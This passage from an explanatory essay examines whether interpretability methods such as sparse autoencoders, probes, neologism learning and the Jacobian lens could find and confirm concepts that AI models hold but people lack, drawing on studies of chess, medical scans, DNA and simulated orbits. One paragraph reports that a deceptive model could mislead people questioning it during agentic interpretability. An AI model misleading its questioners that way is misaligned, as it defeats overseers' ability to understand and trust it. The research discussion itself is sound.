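| Condition | Finds the key step | Solves comparable problems with known methods |
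|---|---|---|
| Model unchanged | 30 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Candidate direction removed | 4 of 100 | 58 of 100 |
| Random direction removed | 29 of 100 | 59 of 100 |

In this example, the model relies on the direction for the key step but not for mathematics in general. The direction could still represent an ordinary concept such as symmetry, so it would also have to pass a novelty filter and the other tests that confirm a concept.

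Starting from a partial proof could be much cheaper than starting from the bare problem, but it might skip the step where the concept mattered. If the unchanged model solves the bare problem in one attempt out of 100, it would fail 300 times in a row about 5 per cent of the time by chance (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). Researchers would need about 300 failures in a row with the direction removed to be reasonably confident that it mattered. Leech and colleagues estimate, again very roughly, that each result cost between $100 and $1,000, so 300 attempts of the same length would cost between $30,000 and $300,000.

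Outsiders can't run this experiment on OpenAI's unreleased model because they don't have its activations, but they can look for constructions that recur in the published papers. If an unfamiliar construction appeared in proofs about unrelated problems, and the model had written each proof without access to the others, the model could probably produce it reliably. Researchers would then have to search older mathematics for the construction, since the model could have learned it from a paper that few people have read.

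## Are new concepts harder to isolate in a language model?

New concepts are probably harder to isolate in a language model than in AlphaZero, although nobody seems to have run the same search on both. One reason is that researchers can probably reconstruct any direction in a language model's layers from human text. Even with a perfect human baseline, they would face other obstacles, some of which would affect a search in any large network.

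### Rare concepts and false alarms

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an SAE finds 100,000 features in a model and only 10 of them represent novel concepts. A novelty filter accepts 90 per cent of the novel features and wrongly accepts 1 per cent of the rest, which would be impressive accuracy for a real filter. It would accept 9 novel features and about 1,000 others, so less than 1 per cent of the accepted features would be novel.

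| Novel features | Correctly accepted | Wrongly accepted | Novel share of those accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 990 | 48% |
| 10,000 | 9,000 | 900 | 91% |

The filter is equally accurate in every row. If an expert took an hour to examine each accepted feature, finding one novel concept would take about 112 hours in the first row and 1.1 hours in the last. So rarity alone makes new concepts harder to isolate. If they are rarer in language models than in AlphaZero, they will be harder to isolate in language models even with equally good tools.

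A second filter would help if its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first. If it were equally accurate, it would keep about 8 of the 9 novel features and only 10 of the 1,000 false alarms, so 45 per cent of the remaining features would be novel. But filters often make the same mistakes. A corpus search and human judges could both misclassify a feature that responds to badly scanned pages as novel. If the second filter repeated half of the first one's false alarms, the share of novel features would still be under 2 per cent.

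Researchers also need to know a filter's false-alarm rate before they can interpret what it accepts. They could estimate the rate by running the filter on concepts that people certainly have. In the first case, half of the accepted features would be novel if the rate were about 0.009 per cent. To be reasonably confident that it was that low, researchers would have to test more than 30,000 known concepts without a single false alarm, which is about as many as Steerling-8B has labels for.

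### One model, many dictionaries

The calculation treats the 100,000 features as fixed, but the set of features depends partly on the SAE. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) compared eight SAEs trained on the same layer of GPT-2 small, with between 768 and 98,304 features. They added features from a larger SAE to a smaller one. If an added feature helped the smaller SAE rebuild the activations more accurately, it carried information that the smaller SAE had missed.

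Leask and colleagues compared features by cosine similarity, which is 1 for features that point in the same direction and 0 for features at right angles. Features whose similarity to every feature in the smaller SAE was below 0.7 usually improved that SAE when added to it. One of them responded to the phrase "make sure". The researchers call such features "novel latents", by which they mean new to the smaller SAE, not new to people.

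Larger SAEs also merge features that a smaller one keeps separate. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. An SAE could learn six features, one for each colour and each shape, so that a blue square activates two of them. Or it could learn nine, one for each combination, so that a blue square activates only one. Training penalises feature activity, which favours the second solution if the SAE is large enough.

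Researchers trained a second SAE on the feature directions of a large SAE to see what those features consist of. The second SAE described each of the 49,152 features with an average of four components from a set of 2,304. The components of a feature for Albert Einstein included science, famous people, Germany and words that start with a capital E. The components explained only about 55 per cent of the variation among the directions, so these descriptions are incomplete.

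An SAE can make familiar ideas look new by merging them into one feature. For example, a large SAE might have a feature for polite legal threats sent by email, a combination not found in any list of concepts. A smaller SAE might represent the same passages with separate features for politeness, law, threats and email. Whether the combination counts as one new concept or four old ones would then depend on the size of the SAE.

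SAEs of the same size can also learn different features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, changed only the random seed, which sets an SAE's starting weights. In Llama 3 8B, two SAEs with about 131,000 features each shared only 30 per cent of them. In the much smaller Pythia 160M, two SAEs shared 42 per cent. Across nine SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35 per cent of the features in each one had no match in the other eight.

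Many unmatched features still had good labels. One run produced a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. The feature paired with it in another run was almost unrelated and responded to short strings of characters inside longer words. A researcher who trained only the second SAE might never have seen the citation feature.

Training several SAEs reduces the risk of missing a concept. If each run has a 30 per cent chance of producing a feature for some new concept, the chance that nine independent runs all miss it is only 4 per cent. But the extra runs also produce many more familiar and meaningless features that the filter could misclassify.

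A researcher might instead keep only features that appear in nearly every run. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) provide some support for this. They trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and found that a typical feature reappeared in about 75 per cent of the other runs. They got much higher figures than Paulo and Belrose, but their SAEs were smaller, and Paulo and Belrose found that overlap falls as SAEs grow.

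Most features reappeared either nearly always or hardly ever. Those that hardly ever reappeared mostly responded to punctuation or bits of spelling. The word "substring" appeared in 39 per cent of their automated descriptions, compared with 11 per cent for the stable features. Removing the unstable features barely affected the model's predictions, even when the researchers removed four times as many to make up for their being active less often.

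Discarding unstable features would therefore remove a lot of junk, but it could also remove a new concept. The unstable features were active on 0.18 per cent of tokens on average, compared with 0.44 per cent for the stable ones. A concept that people lack may also rarely be active in human text, so its feature could be unstable too.

Gerasimov and colleagues also found that unstable features occupy much the same region of activation space from run to run, although the individual directions differ. For example, one run might produce (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), while another produces (2/3, 2/3, −1/3), (2/3, −1/3, 2/3) and (−1/3, 2/3, 2/3). The closest pairs have a similarity of 0.67, so no features match at a cut-off of 0.7, but both sets span the same three dimensions. A new concept could lie in such a region without any run producing a feature for it.

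Schut's team avoided the seed problem in AlphaZero by computing each concept vector as the solution to a convex problem. SAE training is not convex, and Paulo and Belrose blame this for the disagreement between runs. But the AlphaZero method needs pairs of chosen and rejected lines of play. A researcher could compare a language model's correct and incorrect answers to the same question, though these would also differ in length, wording and much else. An SAE trained on AlphaZero would probably vary between runs too, so this instability comes largely from using SAEs rather than from studying a language model.

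### Labels made of familiar words

A language model that labels features has also learned from human text, so it may describe an unfamiliar feature with the closest familiar phrase. The usual tests may not catch the mistake.

Suppose a feature is active at the step in a set of instructions that nobody can undo, such as cutting the cloth or adding the eggs. The labeller, given 20 active passages about sewing and cooking, labels the feature "instructions". Another language model then uses that label to pick out 20 active passages from a mixture that includes 20 random ones. If only one of the random passages contains instructions, the model classifies 39 of the 40 passages correctly. If the 20 inactive passages were earlier steps from the same recipes and patterns, it would classify only 20 correctly. People already have the concept of a step that can't be undone, but the same error could occur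 with an unfamiliar concept, and a researcher who tested the label only against random passages would then record the feature as familiar.

The closest evidence comes from Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained SAEs on language models with random parameters, which had learned nothing. In many settings, automated labels for these models' features scored about as well as labels for features from trained models. One likely reason is that a random network still passes on information about which words it received, so a feature can follow a particular word and a label naming that word will be accurate. A good label score is therefore weak evidence that a model learned a concept, though the result doesn't show how often labellers give familiar names to unfamiliar concepts.

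*When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026), a critique of Anthropic's use of automated labels, repeats the advice to treat these labels as hypotheses and gives a good example of how spelling can mislead. Human labellers may make similar mistakes. In a small test on two features of an image model, *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) reports that scores for a language model's descriptions correlated with scores for people's descriptions. Such agreement is reassuring for familiar concepts, but people and the language model could both miss an unfamiliar one for the same reason.

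Researchers could measure this bias with the two models that Levine and colleagues trained, one on text from before 1931 and the other on modern text. They could have the older model label the modern model's feature for software. If it wrote "office machinery" and the label passed the test, that would be a clear case of a familiar name hiding a new concept. Having the older model also label features for older ideas, such as the telegraph, would show whether it can label features accurately in general.

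The AlphaZero study avoided this problem by teaching with chess positions instead of words. Example passages could work the same way for language models. But people couldn't study examples for millions of features, so they would still need an automated way to choose which features to examine.

### When no label fits

A feature that nobody can describe might represent a new concept. It could also be noise, or a mixture of familiar patterns, such as tax forms and rivers, that no single description fits. *SAGE* (2025) reports that many SAE features respond to several distinct patterns, and its method keeps several candidate explanations for each feature.

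A feature can also be a fragment of a familiar concept. Paulo and Belrose mention an SAE fault in which a general feature for words starting with L doesn't activate on "lion" because a more specific feature activates instead. A researcher who found the general feature would see a strange category, words that start with L except for "lion", because of how the SAE divided up the activations.

Researchers can check whether a feature is noise by changing its strength and seeing how the model's output changes. Paulo and colleagues found that SAE features in later layers had more explainable effects than those in earlier layers, while random directions had uninterpretable effects even in late layers. So an explainable effect is evidence that a feature isn't noise, but an effect nobody can explain could come from either noise or an unfamiliar concept.

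### Unnamed patterns in medical scans

*Glyph* (Holland, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes features that an automated labeller couldn't name. The team trained SAEs on the outputs of models that process abdominal CT scans, radiology reports and laboratory results. The scan model, Merlin, isn't a language model, though it learned partly from written reports. Of 4,285 features, the team kept 397 that predicted at least one disease diagnosed one to four years later.

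For each image feature, a language model read reports from 20 patients whose scans strongly activated the feature and 20 whose scans didn't, then wrote a one-sentence description. The description passed if a language model could use it to sort 40 other patients into the same two groups with at least 75 per cent accuracy. By this standard, 52.5 per cent of the image features were interpretable, compared with 88.6 per cent of features from the reports.

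The gap is partly due to the test, because the labeller never saw the scans and could describe an image feature only if radiologists had written about what it represented. When radiologists looked at the scans directly, they recognised many of the remaining concepts, though Holland and colleagues don't say how many. One feature responded to severely swollen, fluid-filled bowel loops. Radiologists knew this pattern on sight but didn't mention it consistently in their reports. In the terms used earlier, it was closer to knowledge that people use without stating than to something nobody knows.

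Another feature, I87, remains unexplained. It predicted 96 of the 141 diseases in the study, and 52 of these associations remained after adjusting for age, smoking and other possible explanations. The researchers blanked out parts of 15 scans and found that I87 depended most on the liver, spleen, duodenum and nearby veins. I87 correlated with past gallbladder surgery and, less strongly, with liver disease, but neither fully explained its predictions. The researchers suggest that Merlin may have learned an imaging pattern that nobody had recognised. Because I87 predicts so many diseases, it could also be a mixture of several signs of poor health.

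The study also shows one way to deal with false alarms. It tested 604,185 pairs of features and diseases. If no feature were related to any disease, the usual 5 per cent cut-off would still have produced about 30,000 false associations, so the researchers used a cut-off of about one in 12 million. This left 4,463 associations, of which 69 per cent held up in other patients at the same hospital. But these checks are possible only because hospitals record which patients become ill. They can show that a feature predicts disease, but not that doctors lack the concept, because there is no comparable record of the concepts people lack.

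### Concepts that never become features

A new concept may have a feature that is hard to recognise, or the SAE may miss it altogether. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested SAEs on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features. When some features were more common than others, the best type of SAE recovered 43 per cent of them and three other types recovered 7 to 9 per cent. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most frequent. Real activations may be easier or harder, but the result fits Templeton's finding that rare concepts need larger SAEs. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives a theoretical reason why SAEs miss some features. If a feature overlaps with many others, an SAE tends to underestimate its strength and may lose it entirely.

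Researchers use "dark matter" to mean the part of the activations that an SAE fails to reconstruct. For example, if the activations are (3, 4) and the SAE produces (3, 3), the dark matter, or error, is (0, 1). In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) measured how much of this error a linear rule could predict from the original activations. They fitted the rule to 150,000 tokens and tested it on about 97,000 others. It predicted about half of the error overall, ranging from 15 to 72 per cent across SAEs.

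The predictable part suggests that an SAE consistently misses certain directions, which a larger one might learn. In the middle layers that Engels and colleagues studied most closely, the unpredictable part stayed about the same size as SAEs grew, provided the number of active features stayed about the same. SAEs trained on this part alone rebuilt it poorly and produced less interpretable features. They conclude that it probably contains fewer undiscovered features of the ordinary kind than the predictable part does.

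The low interpretability scores don't rule out new concepts, since a labeller would also struggle to describe those. The poor reconstruction is better evidence against them because it doesn't depend on labels. But a concept that isn't a single direction, like the circles for days of the week, could still be in the unpredictable part.

The part an SAE misses can be larger than its overall score suggests. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96 per cent of the variance in its activations but missed 33 per cent of what the paper calls content variance. This is possible because one direction accounts for almost all the variance. If the total variance is 1,000 and 999 of it lies along that direction, an SAE that reconstructs the 999 perfectly but misses a third of the remaining 1 still scores 99.97 per cent. Across the models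 tested, SAEs left 12 to 33 per cent of the content variance unexplained.

These percentages don't measure the same thing as Engels's. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) warns that researchers have used "dark matter" for several quantities that aren't interchangeable. None of these quantities measures how many concepts are missing. A third of the variance might come from thousands of rare concepts or from a few common ones that were poorly reconstructed.

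Training an SAE on a narrower subject seems to help. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) found that SAEs trained on clinical text left less error on such text than general-purpose SAEs for the same model, Gemma-2-9b. A larger share of the remaining error was unpredictable. Someone looking for new medical concepts would therefore do better to train the SAE on medical text, though that means guessing which subject the new concepts belong to.

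### Do human concepts fade in deeper layers?

Finding layers where familiar concepts are scarce could narrow the search. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) claim to have found such layers in a chess program with 270 million parameters. The program is a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. It reads a position as a string of characters and plays at about grandmaster level without searching ahead.

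Lomasov and colleagues trained probes, small models that predict from a layer's activations whether a concept is present, for six human chess concepts such as centre control and knight outposts (squares where a knight is hard to drive away). They probed layers 2, 5, 10 and 15 of the model's 18 layers. In the early layers, the best probes were up to about 85 per cent accurate. By layer 15, accuracy had typically fallen to between 50 and 65 per cent. Guessing would be 50 per cent accurate if half the positions contained the concept. They conclude that the deeper layers drift towards "alien representations".

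The score could also fall because the model has stored the same concept differently. Suppose an early layer has one activation that is 1 when there is a knight outpost and 0 when there isn't. A later layer might use two activations, each 0 or 1, that differ only when there is an outpost. The later layer still records the concept perfectly, but no linear probe can classify all four combinations correctly. If they are equally common, its accuracy can't exceed 75 per cent. The Othello researchers had a simpler version of this problem when they first looked for black and white stones.

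The study included a neural probe that can detect nonlinear patterns across the whole string, but it generally scored 10 to 15 points lower than the other methods. It may have had too little training data, since there were at most 1,500 labelled positions from standard chess and each position had about 81,000 activations (79 tokens with 1,024 activations each). Its failure in the deeper layers is therefore weak evidence that the concepts were absent.

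The high scores in early layers are ambiguous too. Layer 2 is close to the input, so a probe may predict the concept from where the pieces stand. For example, in positions that experts chose to illustrate advancing the a-, b- and c-pawns, those pawns may tend to stand on particular squares. The probe could learn this pattern even if the model had no concept of a pawn advance.

Even if human concepts do fade in the deeper layers, concepts that people lack may not be replacing them. The last layers have to produce a move, and once the network has selected one, it may no longer need to represent the reasons for it. Probing the same layers for plain facts, such as which piece stands on a given square, would be a useful control. If the probe scores for those facts fell just as much, the deeper layers would be discarding or re-encoding information in general. The main experiments have no such control,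 so they don't show that the model has concepts people lack.

### An advantage that AlphaZero lacked

Language models also make one part of the search easier, because they can use words. AlphaZero could produce only moves and evaluations, but researchers can ask a language model to describe its internal states, give further examples and answer follow-up questions. For example, *SAEExplainer* (2026) fine-tunes versions of the models under study to explain their own SAE features, and compares them with Activation Oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about a language model's activations.

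If such descriptions proved reliable, they could outweigh some of the obstacles, since a researcher could ask the model about a feature that the labeller had failed to describe. But the model has to answer in words it learned from people, and training it to describe its states requires examples with known correct descriptions. Those examples will mostly involve familiar concepts, so a model that does well on them might still describe a new concept inaccurately.

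## How can a candidate concept be confirmed?

A candidate that passes a novelty filter may still be noise, a fault in the model, or an idea already known to people the baseline left out. Removing the candidate from the model's activations, as in the earlier proof example, can show that the model relies on it. Researchers must then find out what it means, whether it corresponds to anything outside the model, and whether people can learn it.

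| Test | What it adds | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Have the model describe the concept, then use the description as a prompt | Whether words can convey the concept to a model | Whether people understand the words the same way |
| Compare the concept with measurements | Whether it tracks something real | Whether anyone knew about it already |
| Teach it to people | Whether they can learn and use it | Whether they had it before under another name |
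| Search the literature and ask specialists | Whether somebody had already stated it | What people know but never wrote down |

A candidate can pass some of these tests and fail others. For example, a model could clearly describe a concept and teach it well even if it were no more useful than star signs.

### Giving the concept a word

Neologism learning adds a new word to a language model's vocabulary and trains the word to stand for a concept. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim proposed the method in their position paper. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) tested it in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, mostly on Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small open model from Google.

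The researchers first freeze the model's existing parameters so that training can't change them, then add the new word. The model represents each word as a list of numbers called an embedding. The new word's embedding starts as a copy of the one for a neutral word such as "single" or "accurate", and training adjusts only that copy. The new word can therefore only produce behaviour that the model was already capable of.

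Each training example is a question followed by "Give me a ~concept answer", where ~concept is the new word, along with one answer that shows the concept and one ordinary answer. Training makes the first answer more likely, both relative to the second and outright. Without the second requirement, training could succeed by making both answers less likely, as long as the ordinary one fell further. Hewitt's team used 2,100 examples for each of seven concepts: long answers, short answers, single-sentence answers, overuse of the word "like", flattery, refusals and wrong answers. A stronger model wrote the example answers from English instructions, such as "Flatter the user in your answer as much as possible."

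The researchers then ask the model what the word means. They request synonyms, or put 12 questions to the model and have another model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, condense the replies into one instruction. Finally, they replace the new word in the prompt with a synonym or with the instruction and see whether the model behaves the same way. They call this last step plug-in evaluation. The score is

(result − normal behaviour) ÷ (training examples − normal behaviour).

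For example, Gemma's normal answers averaged 42.9 sentences, and the training examples for the single-sentence concept averaged 1.2. One of the synonyms Gemma gave was "statement". Asking for "a statement answer" reduced the average to 7.0 sentences, which closed 86 per cent of the gap ((7.0 − 42.9) ÷ (1.2 − 42.9)).

| What the prompt contains | Average score | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
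| The new word | 92% | 36% (long answers) | 105% (short answers) |
| The long description | 83% | 32% (overuse of "like") | 127% (wrong answers) |
| The best synonym | 39% | 5% (overuse of "like") | 86% (single sentence) |

The long descriptions did almost as well as the trained words, even though the training included no descriptions of any concept. But a high score doesn't guarantee an accurate description. The description for wrong answers scored 127 per cent, meaning that a judge rated the answers it produced as more wrong than the training examples. It was an instruction to reply with random words or strings of characters and to include spelling mistakes, whereas the training examples came from an instruction to give factually wrong or fatally flawed answers. A judge that rates only wrongness can't tell the two apart. With an unfamiliar concept, researchers would have no English definition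 to compare the description with, so they might not notice the difference.

Some synonyms also seem to reflect where a word's embedding started rather than the meaning it acquired in training. The word for overusing "like" started as a copy of "single", and Gemma's synonyms for it included "solitary", "lone", "isolated" and "single". None closed more than 5 per cent of the gap. Researchers could train the word several times from different starting points and trust only the parts of the description that recur.

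### What "lack" means to Gemma

In an early experiment, the team prompted Gemma for ten synonyms of the word it had learned for single-sentence answers. Its output falsely described the word as Ancient Greek for "not" or "without" and gave "lack" as the second synonym. "Lack" did shorten answers, although the output had looked like a failure. When the researchers requested "a lack answer" to various questions, the average length of Gemma's answers fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, or 65 per cent of the gap. Its lack answer to a request for a tiramisu recipe was "Mascarpone. Coffee. Ladyfingers. Repeat." With Gemini-2.5-Flash, the median fell from 37 sentences to 4.

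Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms, because people see them as unrelated but they cause the same behaviour in models. *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, a blog post about the work, adds that explicitly asking Gemma for a single sentence doesn't produce the same terse tone, so "lack" is in one way the better description.

It is hard to tell how special "lack" is. Among Gemma's other synonyms for the same word, "text" closed 60 per cent of the gap and "record" closed none. Perhaps many nouns shorten Gemma's answers in such an odd request. Trying a few hundred random nouns in the same prompt would show whether "lack" stands out. Gemma and Gemini both come from Google and may have been trained on similar data, so models from other companies would better test whether the meaning is shared.

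Even if "lack" does stand out, it shows only that the models give a familiar word an unfamiliar meaning. Few people would guess that a "lack" answer is a terse one, but anyone can understand it after one example. The concept is brevity, which English speakers already describe with "terse" and "laconic", and the researchers had defined it with an English instruction. People didn't know how these models respond to the word, but that is a fact about the models, and it doesn't help them do anything better than a person can. The other six concepts were equally familiar.

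A further experiment used a less human concept, one whose criterion is set by another network and which most people would struggle to apply. The team trained a new word to mean "likely", where an answer counts as likely if Gemini gives it a higher probability than it gives a reference answer. Gemma met this criterion on 67 per cent of test questions when the prompt contained the new word, compared with 28 per cent when it contained five examples instead. About 63 per cent of the answers given with the new word were also short, so the word may partly mean "short". Even if Gemma learned "likely" perfectly, it would have learned about Gemini's habits and would not have gained superhuman knowledge of anything else.

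Researchers could test a candidate found by a novelty filter by turning up its feature, collecting the answers the model then writes, and training a word on those answers. The model may or may not be able to describe that word. According to the blog post, nobody has worked out when self-description succeeds, and it is an open question whether success is less likely for concepts that aren't closely tied to particular words. A concept that people lack would probably be of that kind.

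### A model that teaches

A description is of limited use if the reader can't ask questions about it. In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) propose having the model act as a tutor, which would hold a long conversation with a person, keep track of what they know and find confusing, and use this to help them understand the model. They contrast this "agentic" interpretability with "inspective" methods such as SAEs, in which researchers examine the internals of a model that plays no active part.

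Their main example for superhuman knowledge is an imaginary chess tutor that combines AlphaZero with a language model. Suppose a player understands sacrifices but struggles with complex positional play. The tutor would introduce a new word for one of its concepts, super_chess_37, and set puzzles just beyond what the player can solve alone. The player could ask questions, which the grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's solutions couldn't do.

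Kim and colleagues suggest testing whether the player has learned the concept by asking the player to predict whether it applies in new positions and comparing the answers with the model's. If nobody can read the concept directly from the model, researchers can instead check whether the player's results improve.

The test positions should be chosen to distinguish the concept from features that usually accompany it, as with the passages used to test automated labels. If super_chess_37 usually occurs where White's king is exposed, a player who looked only for exposed kings could score well. The test should therefore include positions with an exposed king but without the concept, and positions with the concept but without an exposed king.

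Kim's team concede that conversation is an inefficient way to get a complete account of a model, and that the model may leave out important behaviour. A deceptive model could also mislead the person questioning it, so they think inspective methods may suit high-stakes safety work better. They suggest questioning a model while changing its activations, because a dishonest model would then have to keep its answers consistent with what the researchers can see. They also accept that models often can't explain why they behave as they do, much as fluent speakers can't state the rules of their grammar.

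Evaluation is the hardest part. The learner's replies shape the lesson, so no two people receive the same one, and experiments are difficult to control or repeat. The researchers suggest using language models in place of human learners during development, since this is faster and cheaper. This is risky when testing for novelty, because a language model playing the pupil may already have the concept, having learned from much the same text as the tutor. Its success would be weak evidence that people could learn the concept.

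### What a model may be unable to say

Both methods require the model to put a concept into words. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Transformer Circuits, July 2026) suggests that models use much that they don't report. It studied several of Anthropic's Claude models, mainly Sonnet 4.5.

To build a tool called the Jacobian lens, the researchers calculated how a tiny change in a layer's activations would affect the model's scores for every token, both immediately and later in the text, and averaged the results over 1,000 prompts. This gives each token its own direction. Suppose a layer has only two activations, and that raising the first by 1 adds 2 to the score for "spider" on average, while raising the second by 1 adds 1. The direction for "spider" is then (2, 1), and activations of (3, 1) score 2 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 7 on it. A high score means the model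 is disposed to output "spider" if the occasion arises.

The lens can reveal words that the model uses but never writes. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model answers "8", and "spider" appears in the lens at the middle layers. When the researchers swapped the "spider" direction for "ant", the answer changed to "6".

They use the term "J-space" for the part of the activations that a few of these directions can rebuild. To see how much of a concept it contains, they recorded the activations when the model was about to answer "Tell me about" a concept, subtracted the average for other concepts, and split the result into a J-space part and the rest. The J-space part typically held 6 to 7 per cent of the variance. They then asked the model to think of, say, a sport, and tried to replace its choice with another before it answered. Swapping only the J-space parts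 put the new choice among the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent when they swapped the rest.

A small part of a concept's representation seems to control whether the model can report it. This doesn't mean that the model can't talk about 93 per cent of what it knows, because variance is a poor measure of knowledge. Much of the remaining variance may be grammar and bookkeeping, and the study found that SAE features outside the J-space were mostly of that kind.

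Some tasks don't use the J-space. In one test, researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. The model said the passage was in French when asked, and named Victor Hugo when asked for a famous author in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote in fluent Spanish. In another test, the model broke lines of text at the right width even though no numbers appeared in the lens. The character count appeared only when a question required it. This resembles tacit knowledge in people.

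A novel concept could guide what the model writes without being available for report, as the character count did. Researchers could bring the count into the J-space by asking for it, but they knew what to ask for and the answer had a name, which may not be true of a new concept. The basic lens has directions only for single tokens, so a concept with no word might show up as a confusing mixture of related words, or not at all.

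On questions that require the model to work out an unstated fact first, accuracy fell almost to zero when the researchers removed the strongest J-space directions across a wide range of layers. If a superhuman concept plays a part in this sort of reasoning, some trace of it may pass through the J-space, where researchers could look for it. Researchers could also add a candidate's vector to the activations and ask the model what it notices. When the study did this with ordinary words such as "lightning", the model named the added word in most trials. If the model could name familiar concepts but not the candidate, there would be little reason to trust its descriptions of the candidate.

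### Checking a concept against nature

When a model is trained on scientific data, researchers can compare its concepts about blood, cells or planets with measurements, so the check doesn't depend on the model's verbal output.

One partly confirmed case comes from Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models. It examined Pleiades, a model that the company Prima Mente trained on DNA and the chemical marks attached to it. Pleiades can detect signs of Alzheimer's disease from loose fragments of DNA in blood, and Goodfire found that it relied most on the lengths of the fragments. Goodfire then trained a much simpler model on fragment lengths alone, which reached an AUROC of 0.78. This means that the simple model scores a random patient higher than a random person without the disease 78 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

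The simple model uses nothing from Pleiades except the idea that fragment length matters, so its success shows that the signal is in the blood data, not a quirk of one large network. The simple model also worked on an independent group of people, according to Goodfire's *Life Sciences* page. Fragment lengths could still differ for reasons unrelated to Alzheimer's, such as how a clinic stores its samples. A second group helps rule this out if another clinic handled the blood differently. A link to Alzheimer's is also biologically plausible, because the fragments reflect how cells package their DNA and how they die, according to GEN, a biotechnology trade publication.

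The finding remains preliminary. Goodfire describes the work as a pilot study, the claims come from the companies involved, and Prima Mente is still following patients over time. It also isn't clear that Pleiades had a concept people lacked. Researchers were already using fragment lengths in blood tests for cancer, so only the link to Alzheimer's is new. Fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome were likewise both familiar before anyone linked them. Feature I87, from the study of medical scans described earlier, might be a less familiar idea, but nobody yet knows what it measures.

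Other models produce many candidates that nobody can interpret. In *Discovering Interpretable Biological Concepts in Single-Cell RNA-seq Foundation Models*, Claye, Marschall and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on two models of gene activity in individual cells. An immunologist examined a random sample of SAE features and single units from the original models without knowing which were which. An automated method also compared features with known biological processes. The SAE features were easier to interpret than the single units, but nearly half of the SAE features had no interpretation from either the immunologist or the automated method. Some of these may reflect biology that nobody understands yet.

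Claye's team also have a way to turn such a feature into something a laboratory could test. They take a cell that activates the feature and find the most similar cell that doesn't. Then they replace the first cell's gene activity values with the second's, one gene at a time, and record how far the feature's strength falls, which gives a list of the genes that affect the feature most. Because they change only the model's input, the list shows how the model responds to those genes. A biologist would have to change the genes in living cells to learn whether they play a similar role there.

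### A model that predicted orbits without gravity

A model can predict very well without learning the concept that explains its data. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on ten million simulated sequences of planets orbiting suns. The model predicted positions in new solar systems with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect.

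The researchers wanted to know whether the model had learned Newton's law of gravity, in which the force between two bodies is proportional to

m₁m₂ ÷ r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses and r is the distance between them. They trained the model further to predict the force on each planet. If it already represented masses and distances in a usable form, this should have been easy. Instead, its predictions were poor. The team then used symbolic regression, a method that searches for a formula to fit a set of numbers, on the model's predictions for five groups of solar systems. It found a different formula for each group, and all five were wrong. Three of them ignored distance altogether. One was cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), so moving the planet twice as far from its sun would not change the force, when it should fall to a quarter.

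When the researchers gave another model the true masses, positions and velocities, the same procedure found Newton's law in every group, so the procedure was not at fault. The strange formulas may not be laws that the transformer used, because symbolic regression returns some formula even when the predictions are mostly noise. But the transformer clearly hadn't learned gravity in a form it could apply to a new task. The same study found something similar in Othello. The researchers trained models further to reconstruct the board, and the models often got it wrong. Yet the reconstructed board often allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real one, so the models had kept the information they needed to predict the next move.

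The failure isn't inevitable. Vafa and colleagues cite earlier work in which a different type of network recovered the law of gravity from orbits, though its designers had built Newton's laws of motion into it. A follow-up, *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), examines why the transformer failed, which the original study left unclear.

A candidate concept should have to pass tests on data from several sources. If nobody had known about gravity and a team had examined this transformer using only one of the five groups, they could have mistakenly announced a new law of nature. Testing the formula on the other four groups would have exposed the mistake.

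*From Observation to Insight* (Posner, Lei and Schölkopf, 2026) goes further, arguing that interpretability explains the model rather than the world, and that researchers must change how models learn if they want explanations. It notes that SAEs have found known features such as binding sites in protein models, but that models of single cells seem to learn which genes are active together rather than which genes control others. This warning about mechanisms is fair, but the Alzheimer's work suggests that a model can still point people towards something worth measuring, even if it has not learned why the measurement matters.

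### Why language offers fewer checks

Suppose a language model has an unfamiliar concept that groups certain apologies together. We have no instrument for measuring apologies, and asking people what the grouped ones have in common would give results as ambiguous as those of the odd-one-out test described earlier.

Researchers could instead check whether the concept predicts later text, for example whether the person who received the apology wrote back. Testing predictions is better than asking for opinions, because people's behaviour can follow a pattern they haven't noticed. But the model learned its concepts by predicting text, so a correct prediction may reflect only how people write. A feature that predicts which symptoms appear in a doctor's report could track the disease or just what doctors bother to record. Hospital tests could show which, but only because the text describes something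 measurable.

Some uses of language have good checks. A computer can verify a proof or run a program, and researchers can compare a forecast with what happens. Concepts that help with these tasks are the most promising candidates for confirmation. But the check still applies to the result and not to the concept behind it, as with the proofs in OpenAI's October release.

### What a teaching experiment would need

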